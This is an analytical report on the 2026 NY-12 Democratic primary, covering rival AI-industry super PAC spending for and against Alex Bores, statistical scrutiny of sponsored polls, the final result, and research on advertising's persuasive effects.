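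A super PAC reports most of its advertising twice, first in a quick notice and again in its regular report. Transformer's *About This Tracker* says the tracker reads both kinds of filing and automatically replaces old versions with amended ones. If it failed to match some notices to the regular reports, it would count the same advertising twice. Late filings could also explain the difference, but an October count of FEC records still put the PAC's total at $13.16 million, which makes duplication more likely.

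The best estimate is therefore about $16 million for Bores and $8.2 million against him. The total, a little over $24 million, is about three-fifths of Gizmodo's $40 million figure. The Guardian's *New York City House primary emerges as key battleground* reported that AI super PACs had spent $44 million on congressional races nationwide by then, nearly half of it in NY-12.

Much of the rest of the $40 million helped Lasher. By 4 June, outside groups had spent $7.5 million for him, more than they had spent for Bores. His former employer Michael Bloomberg contributed $10 million to the effort.

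### The June debates

Bores had told voters for months that technology billionaires were trying to stop him. By June, other technology donors were spending more to help him, and his opponents made this their main criticism of him.

Lasher raised the outside money supporting Bores within the first 30 seconds of his first answer in the PIX11 debate on 4 June. He said he was the one candidate on the stage "who is not backed by any of the big AI companies". He accused Bores of telling voters "half the story" by talking about the company trying to defeat him but not about Anthropic or the "crypto billionaire" Larsen, according to ABC News' *Democrats spar over big tech during debate for coveted congressional district* (2026). He also brought up an "A" rating that Bores had received from a pro-crypto group.

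Jack Schlossberg said the most important question was whether regulators were "in the pocket of the AI industry". He also argued that the regulation Bores proposed was "a dream come true" for technology companies because it would give them too much control.

Bores replied, "With friends like these, who needs Republicans?" He called the criticism "Trump disinformation" from inside the party, and said OpenAI would be thrilled if any of his opponents won. During the next commercial break, Think Big ran an advertisement claiming that corporate interests had "bought and sold" him. LTF and two of Bores's Democratic rivals were now making nearly the same charge. Afterwards, Lasher told reporters that Bores had done "a very good job perpetrating a fraud on the voters".

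The candidates met again on 9 June at Baruch College, in a debate hosted by NY1 and WNYC that also included Nina Schwalbe. Bores again faced the most sustained attacks, according to PoliticsNY's *NY-12 candidates split on Israel, clash over billionaire bucks in latest debate* (2026). Lasher told him, "I chose public service. You chose Palantir" (Goldiner, *NY's 12th District candidates Lasher, Bores and Schlossberg spar over AI*). Bores answered that he had led the fight to regulate AI, and he presented his time in the industry as a qualification, saying, "I know what actually happens inside these companies, and that's what terrifies them" (*AI foe or crypto bro*).

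Lasher's facts were mostly right, though he was wrong to say that Anthropic was spending "a million dollars". Jobs and Democracy PAC had already spent three times that, and Anthropic said its own gift could not go to campaigns. But people with a stake in Anthropic were spending heavily to elect Bores, who rarely mentioned it. When NOTUS asked him about Public First's spending, he said, "My record here is clear", and talked about the RAISE Act.

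Bores wrote the RAISE Act before Public First existed, and Anthropic had not endorsed the bill when it passed. That is good evidence against the charge that Anthropic had bought his views. It is less reassuring about whether he would owe the company something in Congress, where he might have to vote on a rule that Anthropic opposed. Bores could not legally coordinate with the super PACs, but he could have told voters how he would handle such a vote.

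"Trump disinformation" poorly described what Lasher and Schlossberg had said. The claim that OpenAI would welcome any other winner is also doubtful, because Lasher had co-sponsored the same law.

### How the two networks compare

LTF had more money, but Public First spent a much larger share of its budget on this race. The spending shares in the table come from Citation Needed.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
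|---|---|---|
| Money the network said it had raised | Over $140 million by April 2026 | Over $80 million by 30 June 2026 |
| Spent on Bores | $8.2 million against | $13.2 million for |
| Share of the network's election spending | 33 percent | 56 percent |
| Source of the money spent on Bores | Almost all from named donors | About three-quarters from a nonprofit with undisclosed donors |

LTF disclosed more about its donors in NY-12 than Jobs and Democracy PAC, which ran advertisements praising Bores. LTF paid for its attacks on Bores through super PACs whose filings name the main donors, whereas Jobs and Democracy PAC mostly reported gifts from Public First Action. However, LTF was more secretive about the firms it hired.

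The donors on both sides had money at stake. Andreessen Horowitz invests in OpenAI and other AI companies, which would have to follow any new rules. Anthropic would have to follow them too, and it argued in February that good regulation "means more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". But a company can still gain from a rule if its rivals find it harder to follow, and Citation Needed notes that critics suspect Anthropic of this.

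The suspicion is not very convincing for the RAISE Act, because the law places most of its duties on companies with revenue above $500 million and so gives Anthropic little protection from startups. It is more convincing for export controls, which Public First Action also supports and which would slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

Both networks brought up AI in their advertising when it helped them. LTF opened with the RAISE Act and then turned to Palantir and ICE. Bores's outside supporters mainly portrayed AI as the villain. The advertisement with the robotic voice and the Guardrails Alliance video focused on who was attacking Bores rather than on what a safety law should require. Another favorable advertisement, shown during the PIX11 debate, presented him as a champion of the working class. His own campaign addressed AI regulation more directly, making it a central subject of its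 advertising.

### Counterweight or bidding war

Carson defended the spending by saying that LTF had started the fight and somebody had to protect its targets. Without a rival, LTF could threaten any legislator who wrote an AI bill, and the legislator would have nobody to turn to. After the primary, Carson said every dollar his group raised was a message to officials that none of them would "stand alone when they back AI safeguards". He also denied that the fight was a quarrel between companies, telling Brown and colleagues that it was between "two philosophical movements", both with wealthy supporters.

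The order of events supports his defense, since LTF had spent more than $1 million against Bores before Jobs and Democracy PAC spent anything. Bores's supporters ended up outspending LTF by about two to one, which fits the defense less well, but they could not know in advance how much LTF would spend. LTF had promised $10 million and had more than $50 million in the bank.

Carson's remark that "we win either way" is harder to reconcile with a $13.2 million campaign. If Lasher was also very good on AI, electing Bores instead would have changed little in Congress. The spending makes more sense as a way to show other politicians that Public First would stand by the people LTF attacked. On that reading, both networks were using the race to influence legislators who were not in it.

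Schlossberg instead said that Bores had been caught in a "civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". Molly White similarly told Michigan Public that the antagonism "really mirrors the corporate competition" between the two companies. Donor records give this some support, since most of the pro-Bores money traceable to named individuals came from Anthropic employees or from Larsen, who had invested in the company.

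But the description leaves out a lot. OpenAI denied funding LTF, some OpenAI employees gave to Bores, and unions helped pay for Guardrails Alliance. The largest single source of money for Bores was Public First Action, a nonprofit that received many millions from donors it has not named. They may be foundations worried about AI safety, as Carson's reference to nongovernmental organizations suggests, or people with a financial interest in Anthropic. Public First Action could settle much of the argument by naming them.

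## The rival super PACs' polls

In early March 2026, Public First Action and LTF each gave Transformer a poll of the NY-12 race. Public First Action's poll showed Bores narrowly ahead, while LTF's showed him third, 12 points behind Jack Schlossberg. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* concluded that it was still very unclear what effect, if any, the two networks' spending was having. By then LTF's network had spent more than three times as much as Public First's.

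| | Public First Action's poll | LTF's poll |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores | 20% | 11% |
| Micah Lasher | 19% | 6% |
| Jack Schlossberg | 18% | 23% |
| George Conway | 13% | 13% |
| Other candidates | Not offered | 11% |
| Undecided | 30% | 36% |

Both were sponsored polls, which an interested group pays for and can keep private if it dislikes the result.

### Who ran the polls

Transformer did not name the polling firms, but they can be identified from the figures. Public First Action's figures match Public Policy Polling's *New York CD 12 Survey Results* (2026), a survey of 608 likely Democratic primary voters on 26 and 27 February. LTF's figures match a poll of 300 voters by Schoen Cooperman Research, which West Side Spirit's *Undecided Voters Hold Key in Crowded Race for Nadler Seat in Congress* (2026) named as the super PAC's pollster. That poll was conducted the same week, from 22 to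 25 February, according to West Side Spirit's photo caption.

Who paid Public Policy Polling is less clear, since its results list no sponsor. Our Town's *Race for Congress* (2026) and Briefly's *2 Front Runners Emerge In Race To Represent UES In Congress* both attribute the poll to Dream NYC, the small super PAC that supported only Bores. Two separate polls are unlikely to have produced the same four figures, so Public First Action probably shared an ally's poll or helped pay for it. In either case, the poll's sponsor wanted Bores to win.

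Conway's campaign released a third poll from the same period. GQR's *Conway Competitive in U.S. House Democratic Primary* (2026) reported on telephone interviews with 500 voters between 25 February and 2 March. City & State (2026) reported that Schlossberg had 25 percent, Conway 16, and Bores and Lasher 11 each. Bores thus had 11 percent in both polls from his opponents and 20 percent in the one from his supporters.

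The three firms did all their interviews within nine days, so the gaps between their results reflected differences between pollsters rather than changes in public opinion. Local voters could easily have mistaken them for a trend. In late March, Our Town called the Public Policy Polling figures the latest, compared them with the other two polls, and wrote that Conway seemed to have faded and that the number of undecided voters had dropped slightly.

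### Whether chance could explain the gap

Any poll can miss by chance because the people it reaches happen to differ from the rest of the voters. The standard error is the usual measure of the typical size of such a miss. For a simple random sample, it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is a candidate's share and n is the number of people polled.

The standard error is 1.6 percentage points for Bores's 20 percent among 608 voters and 1.8 points for his 11 percent among 300 voters. Squaring these two numbers, adding the squares and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 2.4 points for the gap between the polls.

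The actual gap was 9 points, or 3.7 times the standard error. If both firms had drawn random samples from the same voters, chance would produce a gap that large about once in 5,000 pairs of polls.

Real polls are usually less precise than this because pollsters count some answers more heavily than others to make their samples resemble the electorate. If this weighting doubled the variance (the square of the standard error) in both polls, the standard error of the gap would rise to 3.4 points, and a 9-point gap would still come up in only about one in 100 pairs of polls.

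The polls differed even more on Lasher. His 13-point gap was about six times its standard error of 2.1 points. Schlossberg's 5-point gap could easily be due to chance, and Conway had the same figure in both polls. Whatever caused the differences mostly affected the results for the two Assembly members.

LTF's poll also had a low number for Lasher, which LTF had no obvious reason to want. This is some evidence that its pollster had not set out to make Bores look weak.

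### How the pollsters chose and questioned voters

Most registered Democrats do not vote in a primary, so a pollster has to decide which ones are likely to vote. Public Policy Polling counted people who said they usually voted in Democratic primaries. GQR drew names from the voter file, the official list of registered voters, and weighted its results to match its own estimate of the 2026 electorate. The published accounts of LTF's poll do not include Schoen Cooperman's method for choosing voters.

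A sample's age mix could have changed Bores's result considerably, but it can't explain the whole gap. In Public Policy Polling's survey, he had 31 percent among voters aged 18 to 45 but only 10 percent among those over 65, who made up 40 percent of the sample. If they had made up 60 percent, with the rest divided evenly between the two younger groups, Bores would have had about 17 percent. He would have fallen to 11 only if roughly 94 percent of the sample had been over 65. Lasher had at least 17 percent in every age group, so no mix of ages could have brought him down to 6.

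Public Policy Polling's sample also had a realistic age mix, with 70 percent of respondents over 45. People aged 50 and over cast 72 to 74 percent of the votes in recent congressional primaries in NY-12, according to an analysis commissioned by AARP, an advocacy group for older Americans.

The same argument about likely voters arose in the neighboring 10th District, where Representative Dan Goldman was trailing Brad Lander in a race he went on to lose. In early May, a super PAC allied with Goldman gave City & State (2026) a Schoen Cooperman poll that had Lander ahead by only 5 points and suggested that Goldman could still catch up by attacking him. Less than two weeks later, an Emerson College poll had Lander ahead by 34. According to Jewish Insider (2026), Goldman's campaign manager complained that Emerson had assumed the "once-in-a-generation turnout" that Zohran Mamdani inspired in his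 2025 run for mayor.

That dispute is a reason to be careful with a Schoen Cooperman poll released by an interested super PAC, but the complaint about Mamdani's voters would not explain the gap in NY-12. Bores had 19 percent among Mamdani's voters and 22 percent among voters for Mamdani's main opponent, Andrew Cuomo, so counting more of either group would have made little difference to his support.

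The firms also differed in how they reached people. Public Policy Polling got two-thirds of its answers by text message and the rest by landline, while GQR telephoned everyone. Some people who ignore calls will answer a text, and they may prefer different candidates. But a later telephone-only poll had Bores at 19 percent, so telephone polls did not always show low support for him.

The list of candidates probably mattered more. Schoen Cooperman included several people who had already withdrawn, while Public Policy Polling offered only the four leading candidates. Bores and Lasher together had 39 percent in Public Policy Polling's poll and 17 percent in LTF's, a difference of 22 points. Of those, 11 points correspond to respondents in LTF's poll who chose someone outside the top four, 6 to its larger share of undecided voters, and 5 to Schlossberg's higher share. This doesn't prove that supporters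 of minor candidates would have switched to Bores or Lasher, but respondents whose first choice wasn't listed had to pick someone else or say they were undecided.

The question order may also have helped Bores a little, because hearing a name early can help a candidate whom people barely know. Before asking how people would vote, Public Policy Polling asked their opinion of each of the four candidates, starting with Bores, and the voting question as printed also named him first. The questions about what voters had heard about Bores came after the voting question, so they could not have influenced the answers to it.

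Leaving out undecided voters widens the gap between the two polls. Among people who named a candidate, Bores had 29 percent in the poll his supporters released and 17 percent in LTF's.

### Choosing which poll to release

A sponsor can also mislead people with honest polls by publishing only the ones it likes. If each side had paid for three identical polls and released only the most favorable, chance would, on average, have raised Bores's number by about 1.4 points in his supporters' poll and lowered it by about 1.5 points in LTF's. That would account for about 3 of the 9 points between the two polls.

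No public evidence shows that either side released its polls selectively, but Think Big's large polling bill suggests that LTF's side had other polls to choose from. Schoen Cooperman also polled NY-12 between 4 and 9 February, probably for LTF, and found Bores at 9 percent.

A poll's sponsor can also choose when to release it and how much detail to include. GQR's memo for Conway gave the results of the voting question and briefly described the method, but included nothing about what voters thought of him. Public Policy Polling's results include every question, with breakdowns by age, sex, race and education, so they are much easier to check.

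### What voters knew about the candidates

In March, the polling firm Hart Research asked 404 likely voters about the race. *NY 12 CD Primary Survey* (2026) names no sponsor, but Bores was the only candidate whose recent publicity the firm asked about, so the client was probably interested in the attacks on him. The firm also reported separate results for respondents who knew more of the candidates.

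| | All voters | Knew at least two of the four main candidates | Knew all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schlossberg | 22% | 26% | 16% |
| Bores | 19% | 25% | 38% |
| Lasher | 14% | 20% | 24% |
| Conway | 10% | 13% | 10% |

Schlossberg led among all voters, but Bores had more than twice his support among voters who knew all four candidates. Only 39 percent of Schlossberg's supporters backed him strongly, compared with 56 percent of Bores's. These results suggest that much of Schlossberg's early lead came from his famous family.

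The last column covers only voters who knew all four candidates. Hart did not publish the size of this group, but 57 percent of voters did not know Lasher or were unsure about him, so it included at most about 174 people. The margin of error on Bores's 38 percent is therefore at least 7 points.

People who could already judge four candidates in March were not typical voters. They may have followed technology news, or been the educated professionals to whom Bores appealed anyway. Bores's campaign could have read the table as a forecast that he would win once voters knew everyone, but other voters could learn the same names later and reach a different conclusion. Enough of them chose Lasher that he won.

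The super PACs' polls may have disagreed because Public Policy Polling reached people who followed the race more closely, which would have helped both Assembly members in its poll. Eighty percent of its respondents had seen, heard or read at least a little about Bores lately. Two weeks later, Hart Research found that only 41 percent had come across anything about him in the previous few weeks.

The wording could explain part of that difference, since Public Policy Polling offered "just a little" as an answer. Its respondents also did not know more about Lasher than Hart's did, since 66 percent had no opinion of him, compared with 57 percent in Hart's poll. Wording is a plausible explanation for Bores but a weak one for Lasher, whose gap was larger.

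### The polls from February to June

Later polls came from sponsors with different interests. The Grand Penn Community Alliance, a group that wanted a new Penn Station, paid for a telephone poll in April. *Polling Results*, Honan's (2026) memo to the group, showed Lasher ahead by 8 points. Most of the memo was about the station, and Honan advised candidates to support rebuilding it in a classical style. The group had less reason than a super PAC to care who was winning.

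In May, Hart and GQR polled the race again, and another firm, Tavern Research, questioned 910 voters, the largest sample of any of these polls. Emerson College Polling's *New York City 2026 Congressional Polling* (2026) reports a poll conducted by text message and email and sponsored by the local television station PIX11. The last poll in the table, by the Siena Research Institute for AARP (2026), covers only voters aged 50 and over. A dash means the sponsor is not confirmed.

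| Pollster and dates | Sponsor | Voters | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Conway | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schoen Cooperman, 4–9 February | Probably LTF | 300 | 9% | 8% | 23% | 16% | 33% |
| Schoen Cooperman, 22–25 February | LTF | 300 | 11% | 6% | 23% | 13% | 36% |
| Public Policy Polling, 26–27 February | Dream NYC or Public First Action | 608 | 20% | 19% | 18% | 13% | 30% |
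| GQR, 25 February–2 March | Conway's campaign | 500 | 11% | 11% | 25% | 16% | 33% |
| Hart, 9–13 March | – | 404 | 19% | 14% | 22% | 10% | 28% |
| Honan, 16–22 April | Grand Penn Community Alliance | 300 | 19% | 28% | 20% | 9% | 23% |
| Hart, 6–9 May | – | 400 | 21% | 20% | 17% | 10% | 28% |
| GQR, 12–14 May | – | 500 | 26% | 23% | 14% | 17% | 20%, with other candidates |
| Tavern, 11–15 May | – | 910 | 20% | 16% | 17% | 9% | 28% |
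| Emerson, 16–17 May | PIX11 | 425 | 20% | 22% | 11% | 10% | 32% |
| Siena, 27 May–1 June (aged 50 and over) | AARP | 416 | 21% | 32% | 9% | 13% | 21% |
| Result, 23 June | | | 35% | 39% | 11% | 6% | |

Hart's two polls are the better guide to how the race changed, because comparing polls by the same firm removes many of the differences in method. Between March and May, Lasher gained 6 points and Schlossberg lost 5, while Bores gained only 2. In GQR's polls, Bores rose much further, from 11 percent to 26. Part of that increase came about because fewer people were undecided or chose someone outside the top four. But his share also rose among voters who chose one of the four, from about 17 percent to 33. Either he gained a lot of support in early March, before Hart's first poll, or GQR had underestimated him in February.

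Emerson's poll came closest to the final order and margin. It had Lasher ahead of Bores by 2 points, and he won by 4. Schlossberg's 11 percent also matched his final share. Between the poll and the primary, Lasher and Bores together gained 32 points, equal to the undecided share in the poll. A simple explanation for why both finished so far above their May numbers is that the undecided voters all chose one of the two, but Emerson did not question the same people again, so the matching figures do not prove this.

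Siena's poll gave Lasher an 11-point lead, but it left out younger voters, so it is consistent with a much closer result. If people aged 50 and over cast 73 percent of the votes and favored Lasher by 11 points, Bores would have needed a lead of about 15 points among younger people to lose by only 4 overall. That is plausible, since he already led Lasher by 9 points among voters aged 18 to 45 in Public Policy Polling's survey. But a fifth of the older voters in Siena's poll were undecided, and they may have split differently from the rest.

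In hindsight, Public First Action's poll was a better guide to the main contenders than LTF's, which had Lasher, the eventual winner, at 6 percent. LTF's poll may still have been accurate in February, because Lasher's campaign gained strength later. Michael Bloomberg endorsed him on 12 March, and Our Town credited Lasher's additional mail and television advertising with reviving a campaign that some had thought was flagging.

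Prediction markets, where people bet on the result, differed from both super PACs' polls. Transformer reported in March that the markets had Lasher well ahead. On 7 April they gave Bores a 23 percent chance of winning, according to Prediction Hunt's *Bores Falls to 23% to Win NY-12 Nom*. That figure is not comparable with his 11 percent share of the vote in LTF's poll, because a candidate with a small share in a divided field can still have a good chance of finishing first.

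Traders could also consider facts that many voters had not yet heard, such as Nadler's support for Lasher and the West Side's recent wins over the East Side. The markets' favorite won, but one election is not enough to judge whether the odds were accurate.

### What the sponsors wanted to prove

Public First Action wanted its poll to show that LTF was wasting its money. Brad Carson told Transformer that LTF had spent nearly $2 million to "smear" Bores and that "the result is that he's leading the primary". Bores's one-point lead was well within the margin of error, so Carson had no basis for saying that Bores was leading. Even a large lead would not have shown that the attacks caused it.

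LTF's poll suited the opposite story, that Bores was far behind and LTF's advertising was working. That result could help LTF persuade donors to keep giving and convince other politicians that fighting it was dangerous. As the title of GQR's memo made clear, Conway wanted to show donors and voters that he was in second place and could win.

A single poll cannot show that advertising changed anyone's mind, because it measures support at one time, not what support would have been without the advertisements. LTF began attacking Bores in December, more than two months before either poll. An earlier poll would have helped, but any change in support could also have come from his fundraising, endorsements or news coverage during those months.

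Schoen Cooperman's two February polls put Bores at 9 percent and then 11 percent, while LTF was running advertisements against him. The 2-point change was smaller than its standard error of 2.4 points, so LTF would have had no sound basis for using its poll to argue that the attacks were hurting Bores, and Carson would have had none for replying that he had gained support.

Public Policy Polling's results contain evidence for both sides. In its poll, 56 percent said what they had seen or heard about Bores was mostly negative, and 9 percent said it was mostly positive. His unfavorable rating was 19 percent, about twice Lasher's 9 percent. LTF could take this as a sign that its message was reaching voters.

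Voters aged 18 to 45 were the most likely to have heard a lot about Bores and were his strongest supporters, even though 58 percent of them described what they had heard as mostly negative. This fits Bores's view, reported by West Side Spirit, that the attacks were making him better known. It would also make sense if young people already liked him and paid more attention when his name came up.

Bores's support barely changed in most polls from March to June, even as spending on both sides grew. The attacks and the favorable advertisements may have canceled each other out, or neither may have mattered much. To find out which, Think Big could have left a random group of households off its mailing list and polled them alongside households that received the mail. A difference between the groups would have been good evidence that the mailers worked. The polls that LTF and Public First Action gave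 Transformer had no such comparison group.

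## The primary result and what the spending changed

Lasher beat Bores by 4,303 votes in the NY-12 Democratic primary, in which 107,890 ballots were cast. With a margin that small, many things could have decided the race, including LTF's $8.2 million in spending.

### The count and the map

| Candidate | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Micah Lasher | 41,940 | 38.9% |
| Alex Bores | 37,637 | 34.9% |
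| Jack Schlossberg | 11,719 | 10.9% |
| Nina Schwalbe | 7,819 | 7.2% |
| George Conway | 6,588 | 6.1% |
| Laura Dunn | 1,477 | 1.4% |
| Patrick Timmins | 330 | 0.3% |
| Chris Diep | 214 | 0.2% |
| Write-in | 166 | 0.2% |

Bores would have won by one vote if 2,152 of Lasher's voters, about one in 20, had chosen him instead. Without any of Lasher's voters, he would have needed 4,304 more votes from the other candidates' supporters or people who stayed home.

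LTF spent about $76 per ballot cast in the race, and the super PACs supporting Bores spent about $148. Conway finished fifth even though his campaign had spent $5.7 million by 3 June, or about $870 for each vote he received.

Lasher won the Upper West Side comfortably, along with many Upper East Side precincts that people had expected Bores to win. Bores did best in the younger parts of the district and carried Kips Bay, Midtown and Hudson Yards. Since Hudson Yards is on the West Side, the vote seems to have split by age at least as much as by the old rivalry between the Upper East and Upper West Sides.

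### Election night

Early returns were close, but the Associated Press called the race shortly after 10 p.m., and Bores was conceding by 10:13, according to West Side Spirit. City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026) reported that he told supporters near Gramercy Park they had "made a mark that won't soon be forgotten".

Lasher spoke at a restaurant on the Upper West Side, with Nadler and Governor Hochul beside him. The Forward reported that he thanked Nadler for teaching him "vision, compassion, and how to canvass voters outside Zabar's", a neighborhood grocery. He then said he would not take his cues on "protecting our kids, our jobs and our environment" from either of the "two big AI companies" that had taken "such an unusual interest" in the seat. Both companies had distanced themselves from the election spending, but his audience would have known which groups he meant.

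LTF did not celebrate when Bores lost, though it had spent seven months trying to defeat him. Josh Vlasto told Axios only that LTF would keep backing candidates who supported a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". Nathan Calvin of Encode AI took this as a sign that LTF knew it was not responsible for the result. LTF also had reason to be quiet because the winner had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and it would have looked foolish boasting that it had helped send him to Congress.

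Others gave the industry more credit. City & State listed OpenAI among the night's winners, and Politico declared that "Big Tech won the race". Calvin argued instead that a backlash against LTF had lifted Bores "to within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". Walsh (2026), in *The New York City Race Where the Establishment Won*, called Politico's verdict bizarre and credited Lasher's victory to the Upper West Side's political clubs. Walsh lives in the neighborhood and was openly pleased with the result.

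### Whether the attacks defeated Bores

LTF's attacks could have decided the race by persuading only a small share of voters. If they moved 2 percent of voters from Bores to Lasher, Bores would have won without them, all else being equal.

Two polls taken in late February and March are the best evidence that the attacks hurt Bores. He and Lasher were both Assembly members whom most voters barely knew, but LTF was attacking only Bores.

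| | Favorable | Unfavorable | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bores, Public Policy Polling | 25% | 19% | 56% |
| Lasher, Public Policy Polling | 25% | 9% | 66% |
| Bores, Hart Research | 37% | 17% | 46% |
| Lasher, Hart Research | 37% | 6% | 57% |

In each poll, equal shares of voters liked the two men. Bores was better known by 10 or 11 points, and all of that difference came from voters who disliked him. Neither poll's likely sponsor had an obvious reason to exaggerate his unpopularity.

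The damage was greatest among older voters. Public Policy Polling found that 26 percent of voters over 65 viewed Bores unfavorably and 15 percent favorably. Lasher's figures were 5 and 21 percent. Among voters aged 18 to 45, 40 percent viewed Bores favorably and 10 percent unfavorably, although voters of all ages were about equally likely to say they had heard mostly negative things about him. Older people cast most of the votes in this district, and AARP's poll at the start of June still showed Lasher well ahead of Bores among them.

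LTF's attacks cannot explain all of the dislike of Bores. Bloomberg Law published its story about his comments at Palantir two weeks before the first of these polls, and candidates also tend to gain critics as they become well known. In that first poll, 43 percent of voters with an opinion of Bores disliked him, compared with 45 percent for Conway and 47 percent for Schlossberg, neither of whom LTF was attacking. Lasher's figure was much lower, at 26 percent.

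Based on the polls, the attacks probably hurt Bores's reputation, especially among older voters. The polls do not measure how many votes he lost, partly because a voter can dislike a candidate without ever having considered voting for him.

### What experiments show about advertising

Political scientists have measured how much advertising changes votes by showing ads to randomly chosen people and not to others. Their results give a rough idea of what LTF could have achieved.

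Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 49 field experiments, many of them on mail, phone calls and home visits. Their best estimate of the average effect of campaign contact on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero. Most voters in these elections already know which party they prefer. Kalla and Broockman found that campaign contact was more persuasive in primaries, where party labels do not help voters choose.

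Campaigning could persuade voters in NY-12 because the leading candidates largely agreed and Emerson College Polling found about a third of voters still undecided in mid-May.

Even so, a single advertisement usually does very little. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The Small Effects of Political Advertising Are Small Regardless of Context, Message, Sender, or Receiver*, tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign on 34,000 people. On average, seeing one changed people's vote choice by less than a percentage point. Attack advertisements did not work much better than positive ones, and the effects were small in both the primaries and the general election.

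This is a problem for the claim that LTF's advertising beat Bores, because his supporters spent about twice as much as LTF. If a dollar of attacks and a dollar of praise had roughly the same effect, the super PACs' combined spending should have gained him votes. For the attacks to outweigh the support, each dollar LTF spent would have had to be more than twice as effective. That is possible, since voters may have stopped noticing the favorable advertisements after the first few million dollars, and an accusation about deportations may have been more memorable than praise for an Assembly member. But one would not expect it from the 2016 experiments.

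The effects of advertising also fade. Gerber, Gimpel, Green and Shaw (2011), in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, studied about $2 million of television and radio advertising for the governor of Texas in 2006. They randomly chose when the television ads would start in each media market and how many would run, and interviewed about 1,000 registered voters a day. The ads strongly affected which candidate people preferred, but most of the effect disappeared within about a week.

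If the same was true in Manhattan, LTF's January advertisement about Palantir would have had little direct influence on June voters. Money spent in the last three weeks would have mattered much more. LTF spent about $4 million in that period, but Jobs and Democracy PAC spent about $10 million supporting Bores.

An attack can also help a candidate who neither made it nor was its target. *Positive Spillovers from Negative Campaigning* (Galasso, Nannicini and Nunnari, 2023) reports a field experiment during an Italian mayoral election with three main candidates. Negative campaigning by one candidate against another mostly helped the third. In a follow-up survey experiment with a fictional election, voters punished the attacker and moved to the candidate who wasn't involved.

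LTF was not on the ballot, so voters who resented its advertisements could not vote against it. For most of the campaign, Lasher could benefit from the attacks without seeming responsible for them, which is consistent with his low unfavorable ratings. By the June debates he was attacking Bores himself, so the comparison with the Italian bystander is weaker for the final weeks.

### Whether the attacks made him a contender

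Calvin said Bores was polling in single digits before LTF got involved, but did not say which poll he meant. The earliest published poll of the race put Bores at 9 percent, but it was from early February, about eight weeks after LTF began advertising against him. Calvin may have seen a private poll from the autumn. Without one, nobody can check where Bores stood when LTF named him.

A low poll number in November would not be surprising. As City & State wrote about another early poll, results at that stage probably reflected mainly name recognition, and few voters had heard of Bores, a two-term Assembly member.

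Lasher's rise makes it harder to credit the backlash for Bores's rise. Lasher had 8 percent in the same February poll, about the same as Bores, and LTF never attacked him. By the primary he had gained 31 points, while Bores had gained 26. A well-funded Assembly member could evidently go from single digits to more than a third of the vote without a super PAC opposing him.

Bores also had advantages before LTF arrived. He raised $1.2 million on his first day as a candidate, and he could campaign on having written a popular law. LTF's attention helped make him better known than Lasher, but as of March the added recognition had not yet won him more goodwill. He led Hart Research's poll among voters who knew all four main candidates, but this does not prove that being better known won him support, because those voters might have liked him anyway.

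A backlash also depends on voters caring who paid for the advertisements. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress told Rogelberg that he was not convinced AI was a top priority for voters. Rogelberg cited a national Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues, though its importance had grown the fastest. National figures may understate interest in a district where AI dominated the advertising, and Bores's message was as much about Trump's donors as about AI.

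Calvin's conclusion is more convincing if LTF helped Bores by motivating donors rather than by annoying voters. LTF's attack gave wealthy supporters of AI regulation a reason to treat one Manhattan primary as a national test. Without it, Bores would probably have had much less than $16 million in outside support. LTF may therefore have helped make him a contender even if its advertisements won him no votes.

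### Endorsements and the West Side vote

The day before the primary, Michael Lange, who writes a newsletter on New York politics, predicted that Lasher would win by 8 points. In *Predicting Every Block in New York City's Three Closest Congressional Races*, he called NY-12 the last district of local institutions, such as political clubs, co-op boards and synagogue mailing lists. He thought Bores had run a strong campaign but had made the race national in a district where that was not enough.

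Lange based much of this on the early vote. Democrats had cast 38,340 early ballots, more than a third of the eventual total, and the median early voter was 63. The Upper West Side accounted for 39 percent of these ballots and the Upper East Side for 29 percent, though the two neighborhoods had almost equal shares of the early vote for mayor a year before.

Lasher's run for Congress had contributed to this difference by leaving his Assembly seat open. Two candidates were fighting a bitter primary to replace him, which gave people in his home territory another reason to vote. Lange found that early turnout at polling sites there was between 70 and 87 percent of the previous year's.

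Turnout alone cannot explain the result, however. The Upper West Side cast about 3,800 more early ballots than the Upper East Side. Even if Lasher had won every early vote on the Upper West Side and Bores every one on the Upper East Side, the difference would have been smaller than Lasher's final margin. If, more realistically, Lasher led by 30 points on the Upper West Side and Bores led by 10 on the Upper East Side, equalizing early turnout by moving half of the extra ballots to the Upper East Side would have cut Lasher's margin by fewer than 800 votes. The turnout gap may have widened on Election Day, but Lasher also needed to be popular outside his base.

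Lasher did well on the Upper East Side, Bores's home ground, where Lange had expected Bores to win Yorkville and the wealthy blocks between Park and Fifth Avenues. This suggests that the race was more than a contest between neighborhoods. Lasher's ties to Nadler, Hochul and Bloomberg probably appealed to older Democrats on both sides of Central Park.

Those endorsements were slow to help Lasher, if they helped at all. Nadler endorsed him on 9 February, but he was still in single digits in LTF's poll two weeks later. His numbers improved after Bloomberg's endorsement in March, but Jewish Insider wrote in May that his institutional backing had not automatically brought him wide support.

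Bloomberg's $10 million for Lasher was also more than LTF spent against Bores. Walsh mentioned this money but gave most of the credit to neighborhood organizing. Clubs and diners may well have mattered, but their effect cannot be separated from that of Bloomberg's advertising money, so the local explanation also depends partly on outside spending.

Lange's forecast supports the view that Lasher had strong advantages of his own. Lange picked the right winner, although he expected twice the actual margin and left Schwalbe out of his prediction. Rogelberg also wrote that people had expected Lasher to win. But the early voters Lange studied had already been seeing advertisements about Bores for months, so we cannot infer from his forecast how they would have voted if LTF had stayed out of the race.

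### The votes that went to Schwalbe

A reader's letter in *Political Bytes, Local Edition*, a July post on the political site Electoral-Vote, offered an explanation unrelated to AI. The reader argued that Bores had tried to satisfy both sides on Israel and lost voters to Nina Schwalbe, who called Israel's actions a genocide. The Forward had noted that Bores's coalition included both pro-Israel moderates and progressives.

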